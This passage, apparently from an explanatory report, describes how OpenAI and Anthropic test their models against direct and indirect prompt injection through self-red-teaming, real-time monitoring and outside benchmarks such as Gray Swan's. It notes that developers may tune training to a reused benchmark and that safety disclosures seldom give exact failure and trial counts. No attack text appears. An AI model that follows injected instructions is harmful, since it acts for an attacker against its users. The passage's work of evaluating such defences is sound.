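OpenAI says it will use self-red-teaming with GPT-Red alongside human and third-party red-teaming, layers of safeguards and real-time monitoring. It reports that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best released model from four months earlier.

Anthropic also cites outside tests. For Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, it reports the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. It later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Outside benchmarks are useful because the developer did not write the attacks, but a company that uses the same benchmark for several models may gradually tune its training to it.

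Published reports often leave out the numbers that readers need to judge such results. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the disclosures showed how much the trials depended on one another, so readers can't tell whether 3,000 failed attempts put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.1% or much higher.
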